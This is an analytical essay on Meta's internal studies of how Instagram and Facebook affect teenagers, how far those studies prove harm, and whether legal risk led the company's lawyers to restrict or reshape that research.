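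Researchers can partly correct for differences between volunteers and users who refuse. If they know basic facts about those who refused, such as their age and hours of use, they can give more weight to volunteers who resemble them. They can also run experiments. If they switch off autoplay for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and those teenagers sleep better than the rest, autoplay was harming the sleep of at least some people in the study, even if the volunteers are not typical users. But such experiments would require Meta to change its product, and it has so far promised only data. The European access rules do not require each user's consent, though researchers must show that they can protect personal data. That should allow more representative samples but give users less control over their own information.

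### Whether American law allows it

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A 2022 California law required online businesses to write a report on each service children were likely to use, assessing among other things whether its design could expose children to harmful content. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

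Both rulings concerned reports about content. In *NetChoice*, the judges suggested that a duty to measure other kinds of risk might be acceptable. A law that made Instagram measure whether notifications at night reduce teenagers' sleep would therefore be more likely to be upheld than one that made it judge which posts are bad for them. Meetali Jain, who runs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, told Hendrix that some courts have begun to accept this distinction between design and content, but warned that companies argue that likes, filters and algorithms all involve protected speech. The US Supreme Court has not settled whether a law can require companies to research product design.

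A settlement avoids much of this difficulty because the company agrees to the terms. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports the criticism that a legislature could never have imposed some of the deal's changes by law. Jain thought the states had won more than legislatures could have, for the same reason. But Meta agreed only in the second week of a trial in which the states were seeking about $200 billion and Meta's internal documents were part of the evidence. A state that wants an auditor inside another company may first need a lawsuit strong enough to force a deal, and such a lawsuit will be harder to build against a company that has stopped studying its users.

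Even then, the oversight is temporary, because Meta's auditor will report for only five years. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack worry that the company will wait for that term to end. They want Congress to replace the auditor with a permanent regulator, funded by yearly fees on large technology companies. The regulator could build up its own research on safe design, including studies that no company would commission, and publish its findings without compelling anyone to speak. But it would still need the power to demand data from the companies, which they would probably challenge in court.

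## What Meta's studies found and how far they prove harm

Meta was studying how its apps affect teenagers long before it agreed to let in an auditor. Leaks and lawsuits have exposed much of that work, and an online catalogue called *Meta's Internal Research* lists 31 known studies. One of its compilers is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who believes that social media harms adolescents. *Mountains of Evidence*, the After Babel article that introduces the catalogue, says some of the strongest evidence of harm comes from Meta. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt.

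The list probably contains more unfavorable findings than Meta's research as a whole, because whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to disclose reassuring studies. The unfavorable findings may also prove less than they seem to. If jurors treat a rough survey as proof that an app makes girls ill, research exposes a company to more legal risk than its findings justify. The argument has centered on four studies, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

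### "One in three teen girls"

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made the most famous figure public in September 2021, quoting slides that Frances Haugen had taken from Facebook (now Meta). A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". In another, from March 2020, 32 percent of teen girls who had felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

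The 2019 slide came from a survey of 22,410 Instagram users in six countries. Each person answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about problems they might have had in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram, such as loneliness or disliking their body. People who said yes at least once got follow-up questions about a single problem, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

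This design left few people answering each follow-up. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, a copy of the slides with the company's comments, reports that fewer than 150 teenage girls answered about body image. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Raychoudhury (2021), then Facebook's head of research, reported that 22 percent of these girls said Instagram made them feel better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5 percent, or fewer than 50 girls, who felt worse, which is probably the source of the figure on both slides.

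With 150 respondents, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points. Even the gap between the girls who felt worse and those who felt better could be due to chance. The figure also covers only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. If 40 percent of girls on Instagram feel that way in a given month, about 13 percent of all girls on Instagram would say the app made the problem worse.

The school districts suing Meta use the figure much less carefully. Their brief, *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), attributes it to a "survey of 22,410 users". The survey was that large, but describing the figure this way makes it sound far more reliable than it is.

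Meta points out that on 11 of 12 problems, including anxiety and loneliness, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt sad, 57 percent said it helped and 9 percent said it made things worse. Meta also objects that the survey measured perceptions and could not establish causation. That is correct, but it applies equally to the favorable answers, so the survey also cannot support Raychoudhury's causal claim that the same slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens".

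The two sides sometimes describe the same result in opposite ways. In a separate survey of about 2,500 American and British teenagers, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Meta reported that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or had no effect. The newspaper reported that 6 percent of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts, and 13 percent of British ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Meta replied that this was about 1 percent of everyone surveyed. But according to Wells and colleagues, about 22 million American teenagers used Instagram each day, and 1 percent of them would be 220,000.

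Meta later did larger surveys. In one of more than 50,000 people, 34 percent of teenage girls said they felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram. Another combined 100,000 people's answers with data on how they used the app, and found that about one in ten often or always compared themselves unfavourably with others on Instagram. These surveys largely solve the problem of small samples, but they can't show whether Instagram makes girls unhappy or unhappy girls spend more time on it.

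Some of the researchers resented how Meta defended itself. The districts' brief quotes one as saying the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Another accepted that Meta had to contest the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to "take responsibility" internally for bad experiences the company could do more to limit. This researcher didn't think Meta needed proof of causation before acting.

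### The survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. The survey associated with him is called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF). It covered almost 240,000 Instagram users and 22 kinds of harm, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

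The survey asked Instagram users what they had experienced on the app in the past seven days. Béjar has said that among users under 16, 13 percent had received an unwanted sexual advance and 26 percent had seen hostility towards people because of their race, religion or identity. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after looking at other people's posts.

The sample is large enough, though people who had a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. The questions are also easier to answer accurately than those in the body-image survey. A girl who receives a sexual message from a stranger on Instagram knows where it happened, whereas a girl who dislikes her body can only guess how much Instagram contributed. Still, a count of bad experiences doesn't show how many led to lasting injury, or how many a different design would have prevented.

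Meta responds that such surveys and its public statistics measure different things. Its public reports estimate the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. For bullying on Instagram, the estimate was 0.05 to 0.06 percent in the third quarter of 2021. A share that low is compatible with a high figure in the survey. If a teenager sees 600 posts a week and 0.05 percent of them are bullying, she has about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one that week. Users may also count content that Meta's rules allow as bullying.

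Both figures may be accurate, but parents would learn much more from the one Meta kept private. That makes the survey most useful in a deception case. It also helps show what executives knew, because Béjar emailed his main findings to Zuckerberg and other leaders in October 2021.

Béjar testified for the states in Oakland in August 2026, before Meta settled. He told the court that he had seen several internal studies of risks to teenagers, but that the company almost always chose growth and revenue over safety, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, said the company had tried to address the risks and had not deceived the public about them.

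### How Project Mercury ended

Meta's researchers knew that surveys can't separate cause from effect. In late 2019 they designed an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the apps as usual. The data would come from surveys, the apps' own records and participants' phones. According to the districts' brief, the team called the project one of Meta's "first causal approaches" to studying Facebook's effect on people's lives and thought its design was much better than outside researchers' work.

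The team first ran a pilot. By September 2020 it had found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The brief's account of the pilot doesn't include the number of participants or the size of the improvements.

Meta then stopped the project. The districts allege that it did so because it disliked the result. Internally, the company said participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company". Nick Clegg, who ran its public affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim" that this accounted for the whole effect. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies, which had known that cigarettes were harmful.

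In December 2020 Meta answered written questions from the US Senate. One asked whether Meta could determine if increased use of Facebook by teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and another asked the same about anxiety. Meta answered "No" to both, which the districts call a lie.

The allegations became public in November 2025. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). In comments on X quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), he said the finding came from a pilot and showed only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them "felt better when they stopped using it".

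Stone describes a real weakness. Participants knew they had left Facebook, and anyone who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better and so reported that they did. But his description also fits people who were right about what Facebook was doing to them. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed more evidence, perhaps on whether participants slept longer or saw friends more often, since those measures depend less on mood.

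Researchers run pilots largely to find flaws, and they normally respond to a flaw by changing the main study. Meta has not publicly explained why this flaw ended the project, and the districts haven't proved their explanation. Their brief quotes selected passages, and most of the underlying documents were still not public in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

The charge of lying to the Senate is also weaker than it first appears, because the pilot was about Facebook in general and nothing in the brief's account of it concerns teenage girls. But the senators had asked what Meta was *able* to determine. A company that had records of how teenagers used its apps and had surveyed thousands of them about their mood could surely have looked for a correlation. Meta's answer of "No" is therefore easier to defend as a statement of what it had established than of what it could have found out.

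### What a few weeks off social media can show

As Mercury was ending, Meta was taking part in a much larger experiment of the same kind, as part of the collaboration with outside academics on the 2020 US election. One observer criticised that collaboration for giving Meta's staff too much influence. The experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and eight of the paper's 27 co-authors worked for Meta, according to Libertarian Guide's *No, That Viral Study Doesn’t Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*. Meta was evidently willing to let someone study what happened when people left its apps, though the results on emotional state took more than four years to appear.

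Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared people who left Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the election with people who left for only the first of those weeks. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The longer break from Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, a group closer than most to the teenagers in the lawsuits.

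| Experiment | Time off | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and Gentzkow's earlier experiment, 2018 | Four weeks off Facebook, compared with none | 0.09 |
| Project Mercury pilot, 2020 | One week off Facebook | Not public |
| Election study, Facebook, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.060 |
| Election study, Instagram, 2020 | Six weeks, compared with one | 0.041 |

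All the known results point the same way, and the published effects are small. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), Allcott and colleagues estimated the average effect across all three emotions and both apps at 0.038 standard deviations, and compared this to 3.8 percent of people feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The magazine also cites Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist who thinks researchers should distrust any effect below 0.21. Small biases, such as those from participants' expectations, could produce an effect of 0.06, and a bigger sample wouldn't remove them. Chance is less of a worry, because an experiment with 35,000 participants can detect effects far smaller than 0.21.

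The average effect can also be small when a minority of users are seriously affected. If 6 percent of users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average improvement would be 0.06 standard deviations. Joseph Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist quoted by The Conversation, makes a similar point about Meta's public defence, arguing that studies of the average user can be accurate and still misleading because an app with billions of users can harm many people without moving the average much. We can't tell from these results whether that is happening, because other patterns would produce the same average, such as some users getting better while others get worse.

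Blinding is the hardest problem to fix. Gentzkow told Owen (2024) that "we don't have a sugar pill for Facebook", so researchers can't hide from participants which group they are in. The election study partly dealt with this by having everyone leave for at least a week, so both groups spent some time away. But participants had to be willing to leave. If the most compulsive users refused, the study may have missed the people with the most to gain from leaving.

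Other limits matter more for teenagers. Someone who quits the app alone loses touch with friends who still use it, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a whole school quit. A few weeks off the app may not undo years of use in childhood. The election study also involved adults, whereas K.G.M. was on Instagram at nine.

The experiments also remove Instagram's posts together with design features such as infinite scroll and notifications. Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not show whether the posts or the design caused the harm, and because of Section 230 the plaintiffs had to base their case on the design.

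The later results cast some doubt on the Mercury pilot. A simple experiment needs about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. If the pilot was much smaller, a clear positive result was either partly luck or evidence of a larger effect than the election study found, and only a bigger study could have shown which. *Deactivation Experiment*, from CSMaP at New York University, describes pilots with 894 people in three countries and a plan to follow them with a global trial.

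### Hidden like counts

Project Daisy came closer to testing what the plaintiffs have to prove, because Meta changed one feature without changing people's posts. In 2019, Meta began testing a version of Instagram that hid like counts on other people's posts but still showed users the counts on their own.

A Harvard case study of Haugen's documents, *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), describes the results. Users cared less about likes and noticed "positive impacts on themselves, and on others". They also used the app less and found it harder to tell which posts were popular. Instagram's revenue fell by 1 percent, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. Instagram took in about $22 billion in 2020, so 1 percent was about $220 million a year.

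The slide that Zuckerberg saw in 2020 was less encouraging about teenagers' health. According to Wells and colleagues, it read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures." Both findings can be true, because a teenager can worry less about likes and still give the same answers about her life in general.

Meta's researchers tentatively recommended hiding like counts on Instagram in March 2020 but called it "a judgment call". Meta waited until May 2021, then kept the counts visible by default and let users hide them. It said it made the change optional because some people had found it helpful and others annoying. Critics, including the states that sued Meta, say the company held back a helpful feature because it cost money.

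The test gives that criticism only limited support. If hiding likes didn't measurably improve overall well-being, Meta gave up little health benefit by making it optional. Daisy is some of the best evidence in Meta's favour, because it suggests that visible like counts do little general harm. But it doesn't show that notifications or autoplay are harmless, and a broad measure of well-being may miss a smaller benefit to the teenagers who worry most about likes.

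A study that finds no harm can still hurt a company if its executives discuss the result cynically. When Meta's executives discussed how to present this mild result to Zuckerberg, they wrote that press and parents would take a launch as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users". Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, did say publicly that the change had made little difference to how people felt, which makes it harder to call the launch deceptive. But a jury could still read the message as a plan to look caring.

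### Enough warning to look further

None of the four studies proves that Instagram makes teenagers ill. A plaintiff needs other evidence, such as her medical history and expert testimony, to show that the app injured her in particular. Internal studies are much better evidence of whether the company had enough warning that it should have told users or investigated further.

Much weaker evidence can be enough for that. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand set out a common way to think about negligence, which is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose an app has a 10 percent chance of doing $1,000 of harm to each of 220,000 teenagers, or $220 million in all, and a good study would lead to a change that halved the harm. The study is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $220 million = $11 million to society. A company that refused to spend $5 million on it would be acting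 unreasonably, even though the app is probably harmless.

| Study | Evidence of harm | Reason to look further |
|---|---|---|
| Body-image survey | Weak, since fewer than 150 girls gave their impressions | Good, and Meta did run larger surveys |
| Bad experiences survey | Good on how often users met unwelcome behaviour, weak on lasting injury | Strong, because some of the experiences were serious and common |
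| Project Mercury pilot | Some, but with no blinding and no public figure for its size | Strong, but Meta stopped |
| Project Daisy | Little sign that visible like counts harm overall well-being | Modest, mainly for other features and vulnerable teenagers |

Mercury looks worst for Meta on this test. The company could reasonably have said in 2020 that a one-week pilot proved nothing about teenagers on Instagram, but the pilot's limits were also a good reason to continue the research.

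A duty to warn the public requires more evidence than a duty to investigate. If companies had to publish a warning after every worrying survey, users would soon ignore the warnings. A label saying "Instagram worsens body image in one in three girls" would have been misleading when based on fewer than 150 answers, but Meta could fairly have said that some girls who already feel bad about their bodies say Instagram makes them feel worse.

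Some disputes are over whether a company reported its results fairly. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about "problematic use", meaning roughly a loss of control that disrupts sleep, relationships or work. It classed 3.1 percent as severe cases and 55 percent as mild. According to the districts' brief, Meta then published research giving 3.1 percent as an "upper bound" for all problematic use. A category that includes more than half of users is too broad to be much of a health warning, so Meta had some reason to leave out the mild cases, but "upper bound" was still a poor description. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, found a rate of 12.5 percent, which the districts say Meta never disclosed. A plaintiff can argue that the published number was misleading without proving that Facebook caused anyone's problematic use.

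### What critics of the verdicts get right

Critics of the 2026 verdicts can reasonably argue that a jury that relies on the leaked slides punishes Meta for asking teenagers how they felt. The published experiments find small average effects, the surveys record what teenagers believe, and Daisy found no change in overall well-being. Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, which reproduces the slides, says they are not the "smoking gun" that the press described. Jurors, however, may remember a heading about making one in three girls feel worse.

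Lawyers do stretch the findings. In their brief, the districts' lawyers quote the larger sample for the body-image figure. They also cite a Meta survey in which parental supervision had no association with how much control teenagers felt they had over their use, and conclude that parents and family circumstances "are not to blame". But a lack of association in one survey doesn't show that parents make no difference. Parents may supervise more because their children are already struggling, which would hide any benefit of supervision.

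The critics' argument is weaker against the verdicts. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether Instagram's design had harmed one young woman, and a small average effect doesn't rule that out. Jurors heard experts from both sides testify about her. On failure to warn, internal studies are legitimate evidence of what Meta knew or should have known, even if they wouldn't meet a medical journal's standard of proof.

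In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) offer seven lines of evidence on whether social media is reasonably safe for children, which they call the "product safety question". They separate this from the question of whether social media caused the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. A product can injure some of its users without explaining a national trend, so doubts about the trend, which are common among researchers, do not settle a product case. But Haidt and Rausch also believe the harm is large enough to show up across the whole population, which Meta's surveys can't establish.

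To limit misreading, judges can tell jurors to consider a document only as evidence of what the company knew, though jurors may find it hard to ignore the rest. Judges can also end a case before trial if the evidence is too weak. Meta and the other companies asked the federal judge in Oakland to do this in the case of Breathitt County, the Kentucky school district that later settled, but the judge refused in the 2026 *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*. That decision means only that a jury could reasonably have found for the district.

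A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because the research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", as he thought had happened after a famous leak, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The leaked slides support him to some extent, but secrecy made them easier to misread. Meta released the two sets of slides, with its comments, about two weeks after the newspaper story, when "one in three" was already well known. If it had published the survey in 2019 with the number of girls who answered, reporters and lawyers would have found it much harder to present the figure as a fact about all teenage girls.

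## Whether legal risk made Meta cut back its research

The day after the slide about "one in three teen girls" made the news, Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives that he was considering changing how Meta studied social issues. Meta did change its approach. There is good evidence that lawyers later shaped some of its research because of legal risk, but much less evidence on whether the company did less research overall.

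A company can cut back on research by running fewer studies, asking narrower questions, letting fewer employees read the results or publishing less. Some of these do more harm than others. A study that only a few dozen employees are allowed to read can still lead to a safer product, but a survey that doesn't ask about mood can't show that an app makes people miserable.

### The email of September 15, 2021

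New Mexico's attorney general obtained Zuckerberg's email through discovery, and it became public in February 2026. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it at length. "Apple, for example, doesn't seem to study any of this stuff," Zuckerberg wrote, adding that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He wrote that YouTube "seems to intentionally bury its head in the sand" and that Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for such research. He complained that Meta looked as if it had more child sexual abuse material than Apple because it reported more.

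Zuckerberg's email plainly explains why a company might prefer not to know, but his worry was bad press. In the published passages he objected that the media used Meta's research against it and that leaks made the work harder, and he did not mention lawsuits. He did head the email "privileged and confidential", which didn't keep it from New Mexico but may mean he expected an opponent in court to ask for it one day.

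Some later accounts make the email sound more drastic than the passages in The Verge do. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reported that Zuckerberg had suggested doing less safety research. Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, wrote that he had asked whether Meta should stop studying harm to users' mental health. They may have seen more of the exchange. In one of the passages in The Verge, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should "be commended" for its research.

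Two executives replied in favour of continuing. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting the research to problems that clearly correlated with use of Meta's products. A company trying to stay ignorant would instead drop the topics where it most expected to find harm. David Ginsberg, another vice president, said the work was important for building a good product.

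Guy Rosen, who led Meta's work on safety, then drew up several options. They ranged from centralising the teams that studied highly sensitive topics, which would give Meta more control over who saw their work, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce it shortly after Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress, but he objected that the news would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something".

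Meta made the announcement before he testified. About 50 researchers moved from product teams into one central group covering subjects such as well-being, politics and misinformation, according to The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021). Pratiti Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, said the move would help the group's members collaborate. That may be true, but the emails show that executives also wanted tighter control over access. The emails also show that executives discussed disbanding the teams and chose to keep them.

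### Leaks and lawsuits call for different precautions

Meta's precautions are a clue to whether it feared leaks or lawsuits. A company can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who reads its research, but this does not protect it from discovery, because plaintiffs can demand documents from a private discussion group as easily as from an open one. To guard against lawsuits, it has to keep damaging statements from being written, or send them through a lawyer and hope that privilege covers them.

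Most of Meta's early cutbacks fit a fear of leaks. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) reported that in the autumn of 2021 Meta's legal and communications staff pulled two talks from an internal research conference because someone might leak them. One was about how researchers could cope with bad press. Another ten of the 70 approved talks went through a second, stricter review. Meta also closed many discussion groups that had been open to all staff, including those of its integrity division, which works on safety. Employees pointed out that this would not have stopped Frances Haugen from leaking documents, because she had worked in that division.

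Heath also reported that some researchers would need approval from more managers before starting projects. Such a rule can reduce the number of studies even if nobody bans any. Meta confirmed that it was changing how staff shared information, but said the discussions had begun earlier in the year. Andrew Bosworth, one of its most senior executives, told employees that the company had grown too large for everyone to benefit from reading everything.

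Meta also took precautions against lawsuits. Six weeks after Haugen's leak, it changed its policy on research into topics such as children, race and harassment, and suggested that researchers involve lawyers, according to *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*. A second news report, *Former Meta researchers*, adds that the company advised them to "be mindful" of how they framed studies and to avoid terms like "illegal". Involving a lawyer may help to keep a report out of court, though it doesn't stop a newspaper from quoting a leaked copy.

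An internal explanation of the new policy referred to "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research" on sensitive topics. The word "conducting" suggests that Meta worried about having certain findings as well as about sharing them. Meta told The Washington Post, which published the passage, that the changes were meant to make research more accurate and more useful in product decisions.

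A company may find it hard to separate the two fears. *Investigators mine a Meta whistleblower's 2021 disclosures to build discovery roadmaps* (Kazakian and Martinian, 2026) describes how plaintiffs' teams use Haugen's files to decide whose documents to request and which words to search for. A leak can therefore make later lawsuits more effective.

### What the whistleblowers described

In 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, mostly about the company's virtual reality headsets. Sattizahn, a neuroscientist who had worked at Meta for six years, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 9 (Sattizahn, 2025). He and his former colleague Cayce Savage then answered senators' questions in writing.

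In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn wrote that lawyers stopped entire studies because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the data, and held up others until researchers agreed to collect less incriminating data. He wrote that lawyers also ruled out some ways of analysing results, told him how to phrase reports and decided who could read them. With rare exceptions, he wrote, they edited the results in every report he published at Meta after the 2021 leak.

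His most specific example concerns a study that linked virtual reality to emotional and psychological harm, particularly among women. He says a Meta lawyer then demanded that he remove all survey questions about emotion or psychological well-being. When he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If this is accurate, the company saw one bad result and stopped asking the questions that might produce more, which is almost exactly what the theory of strategic ignorance predicts.

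He also says lawyers warned him that if he ignored their advice, he might have to answer publicly for his findings. A researcher who has seen colleagues questioned under oath about their slides may choose a safer topic even without a formal ban.

Savage was the only researcher who specialised in young people's use of the headsets. When Meta was planning to lower the minimum age from 13 to 10, she wanted to study children aged 10 to 12. Savage (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* that her assigned lawyer took several months to find a way to do this, and that Meta's lawyers never gave permission. After they also stopped her from studying how the headsets harmed children, she looked for evidence in public app reviews. She says research leaders told her that the new rules would protect researchers if their work leaked, while a lawyer told her that the rules would "mitigate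 risk" to Meta.

Meta denies most of this. A spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had stitched together a few examples to fit "a predetermined and false narrative". The company says that it has never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, that its lawyers never edit research results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue.

Another spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Savage replied that Meta does not always carry out the studies it approves, and gave the example of Project Horton, a study of ways to establish users' ages. Meta says research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates. Savage answered that the controls had come out before Meta approved the study, so they couldn't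 explain why Meta later dropped it.

Sattizahn added that he and the other whistleblowers had done many of the studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. The total doesn't show which questions the studies covered or whether lawyers changed the results. But 180 approvals make a general shutdown unlikely, and the whistleblowers don't allege one. They complain that Meta avoided particular questions.

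The accounts of Sattizahn and Savage largely agree, but they were colleagues who came forward together, so they are not fully independent witnesses. Both worked mainly on headsets, whereas the lawsuits centre on Instagram. Savage says Instagram researchers told her about the same kind of interference, but that evidence is second-hand.

### Four sets of messages and three judges

Internal Meta messages from November 2022 to July 2023 relate more directly to Instagram. The federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health had already begun by then. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia described the messages in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion*.

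In two of the four documents, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government lawyers investigating the company could use those parts. A third discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in court. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had used the words "remove", "block" and "limit".

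Meta claimed privilege, but Williams rejected the claim under the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed advice to obscure its liability, but added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had actually done so. Meta responded that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

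In January 2026, two California courts considered the same documents and let Meta keep its privilege. The ruling by Peter Kang, a federal magistrate judge, gives a better idea of what happened to the research. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the first two documents concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Researchers discussed rewording the proposal but "ultimately" did not. Another document showed that they had talked with lawyers about redesigning the study. The slides for executives did change after a lawyer suggested edits. Kang concluded that Meta had not destroyed evidence, because it had kept the earlier versions, and he ordered Meta to hand those versions over.

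The judges disagreed about whether Meta could keep the advice secret. A company can reshape its research for legal reasons without destroying any evidence, so Kang's ruling does not contradict Williams's description of the lawyers' motives. The messages are the best evidence that legal risk affected research on teenagers. They also show that the effect was limited, since one proposal kept its wording and the clearest change was to a presentation of findings Meta already had.

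The Los Angeles court went further in Meta's favour. It held that lawyers' advice on "the direction of a client's future research activities" stays privileged as long as the client doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta, quotes this passage and argues that companies routinely get such advice. It cites a guide for company lawyers on how to avoid creating the "Internal Document from Hell".

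If the Chamber is right, Meta's lawyers did nothing unusual, which makes it more likely that legal risk affects research at other companies too. The Los Angeles rule makes this influence hard to detect. When a lawyer advises against a study and nobody runs it, there are no results to find in discovery, and the advice stays secret.

The District of Columbia's appeals court declined in July 2026 to overturn Williams's order. It held only that she had not made a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), so it did not endorse her reasoning.

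A month later, the states suing Meta in Oakland wanted Sattizahn to testify about lawyers changing his work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude his testimony entirely, although she doubted that research on headsets was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research "business advice" and "not protected". She also said that a researcher could describe what a report had contained before the changes, even if the lawyer's instructions were privileged. The case settled five days later.

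### The well-being team and the lawsuits

George Volichenko testified in the same trial that his manager said Instagram's well-being team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits, which points to a different effect of legal risk. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) paraphrased this as "primarily", but MLex (2026) and *Ex-Meta scientist says wellbeing team partly aimed to shield company from lawsuits* (Daily Journal, 2026) both quote him as saying "partially".

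Meta had a use for such a team in court, since in earlier trials it had cited the team's little-used break reminders as proof that it protected teenagers. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which a company facing lawsuits closes its well-being teams. It is also what one would expect from a company that wants to look careful without spending much.

Volichenko blamed growth targets, not lawyers, for the team's failures. His colleagues wanted Instagram to turn on the reminders by default, because few people change their settings. They thought Meta would never agree to this for all teenagers, so they asked for it only for new 13-year-old users. Meta still refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he testified, referring to measures of how long and how often people use Meta's apps.

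He also testified that Meta routinely marked sensitive messages as privileged, including "essentially anything that we wouldn't want the public to see". Meta's lawyers have told the judge that the company did nothing wrong. They established on cross-examination that he had rarely stayed at any company for more than two years. That may explain why he left after 11 months, but it has little bearing on what his manager said.

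### Privacy, budgets and bad studies

Fear of leaks explains many of the changes in 2021, but Meta has offered other explanations, including privacy law. If privacy law were the main reason, the restrictions should mostly concern information that could identify children, and researchers should be able to satisfy the lawyers by getting parents' consent or removing names.

Some of the evidence is consistent with legal risk having made Meta cut back its research. During an interview in Germany, a mother encouraged her elder son to describe how his younger brother used a headset. The whistleblowers say the researchers learned of sexual harm to the younger boy and that Meta had the data erased. Meta did not confirm or directly dispute this, but said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with the US children's privacy law and Europe's data protection law, the GDPR. Sattizahn and Savage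 reply that those laws did not apply, because the researchers collected no data from the younger boy and none that identified him, and the mother had consented.

Their argument is stronger for the American law, which covers information that online services collect from children. The GDPR protects anyone's personal data, no matter who supplies it, so it could cover a recording in which a boy talks about his brother. But Meta could have removed the details that identified the family and kept the finding. Privacy law also doesn't explain why a lawyer would remove questions about emotion from a survey, or why anyone would cut a passage because investigators might use it.

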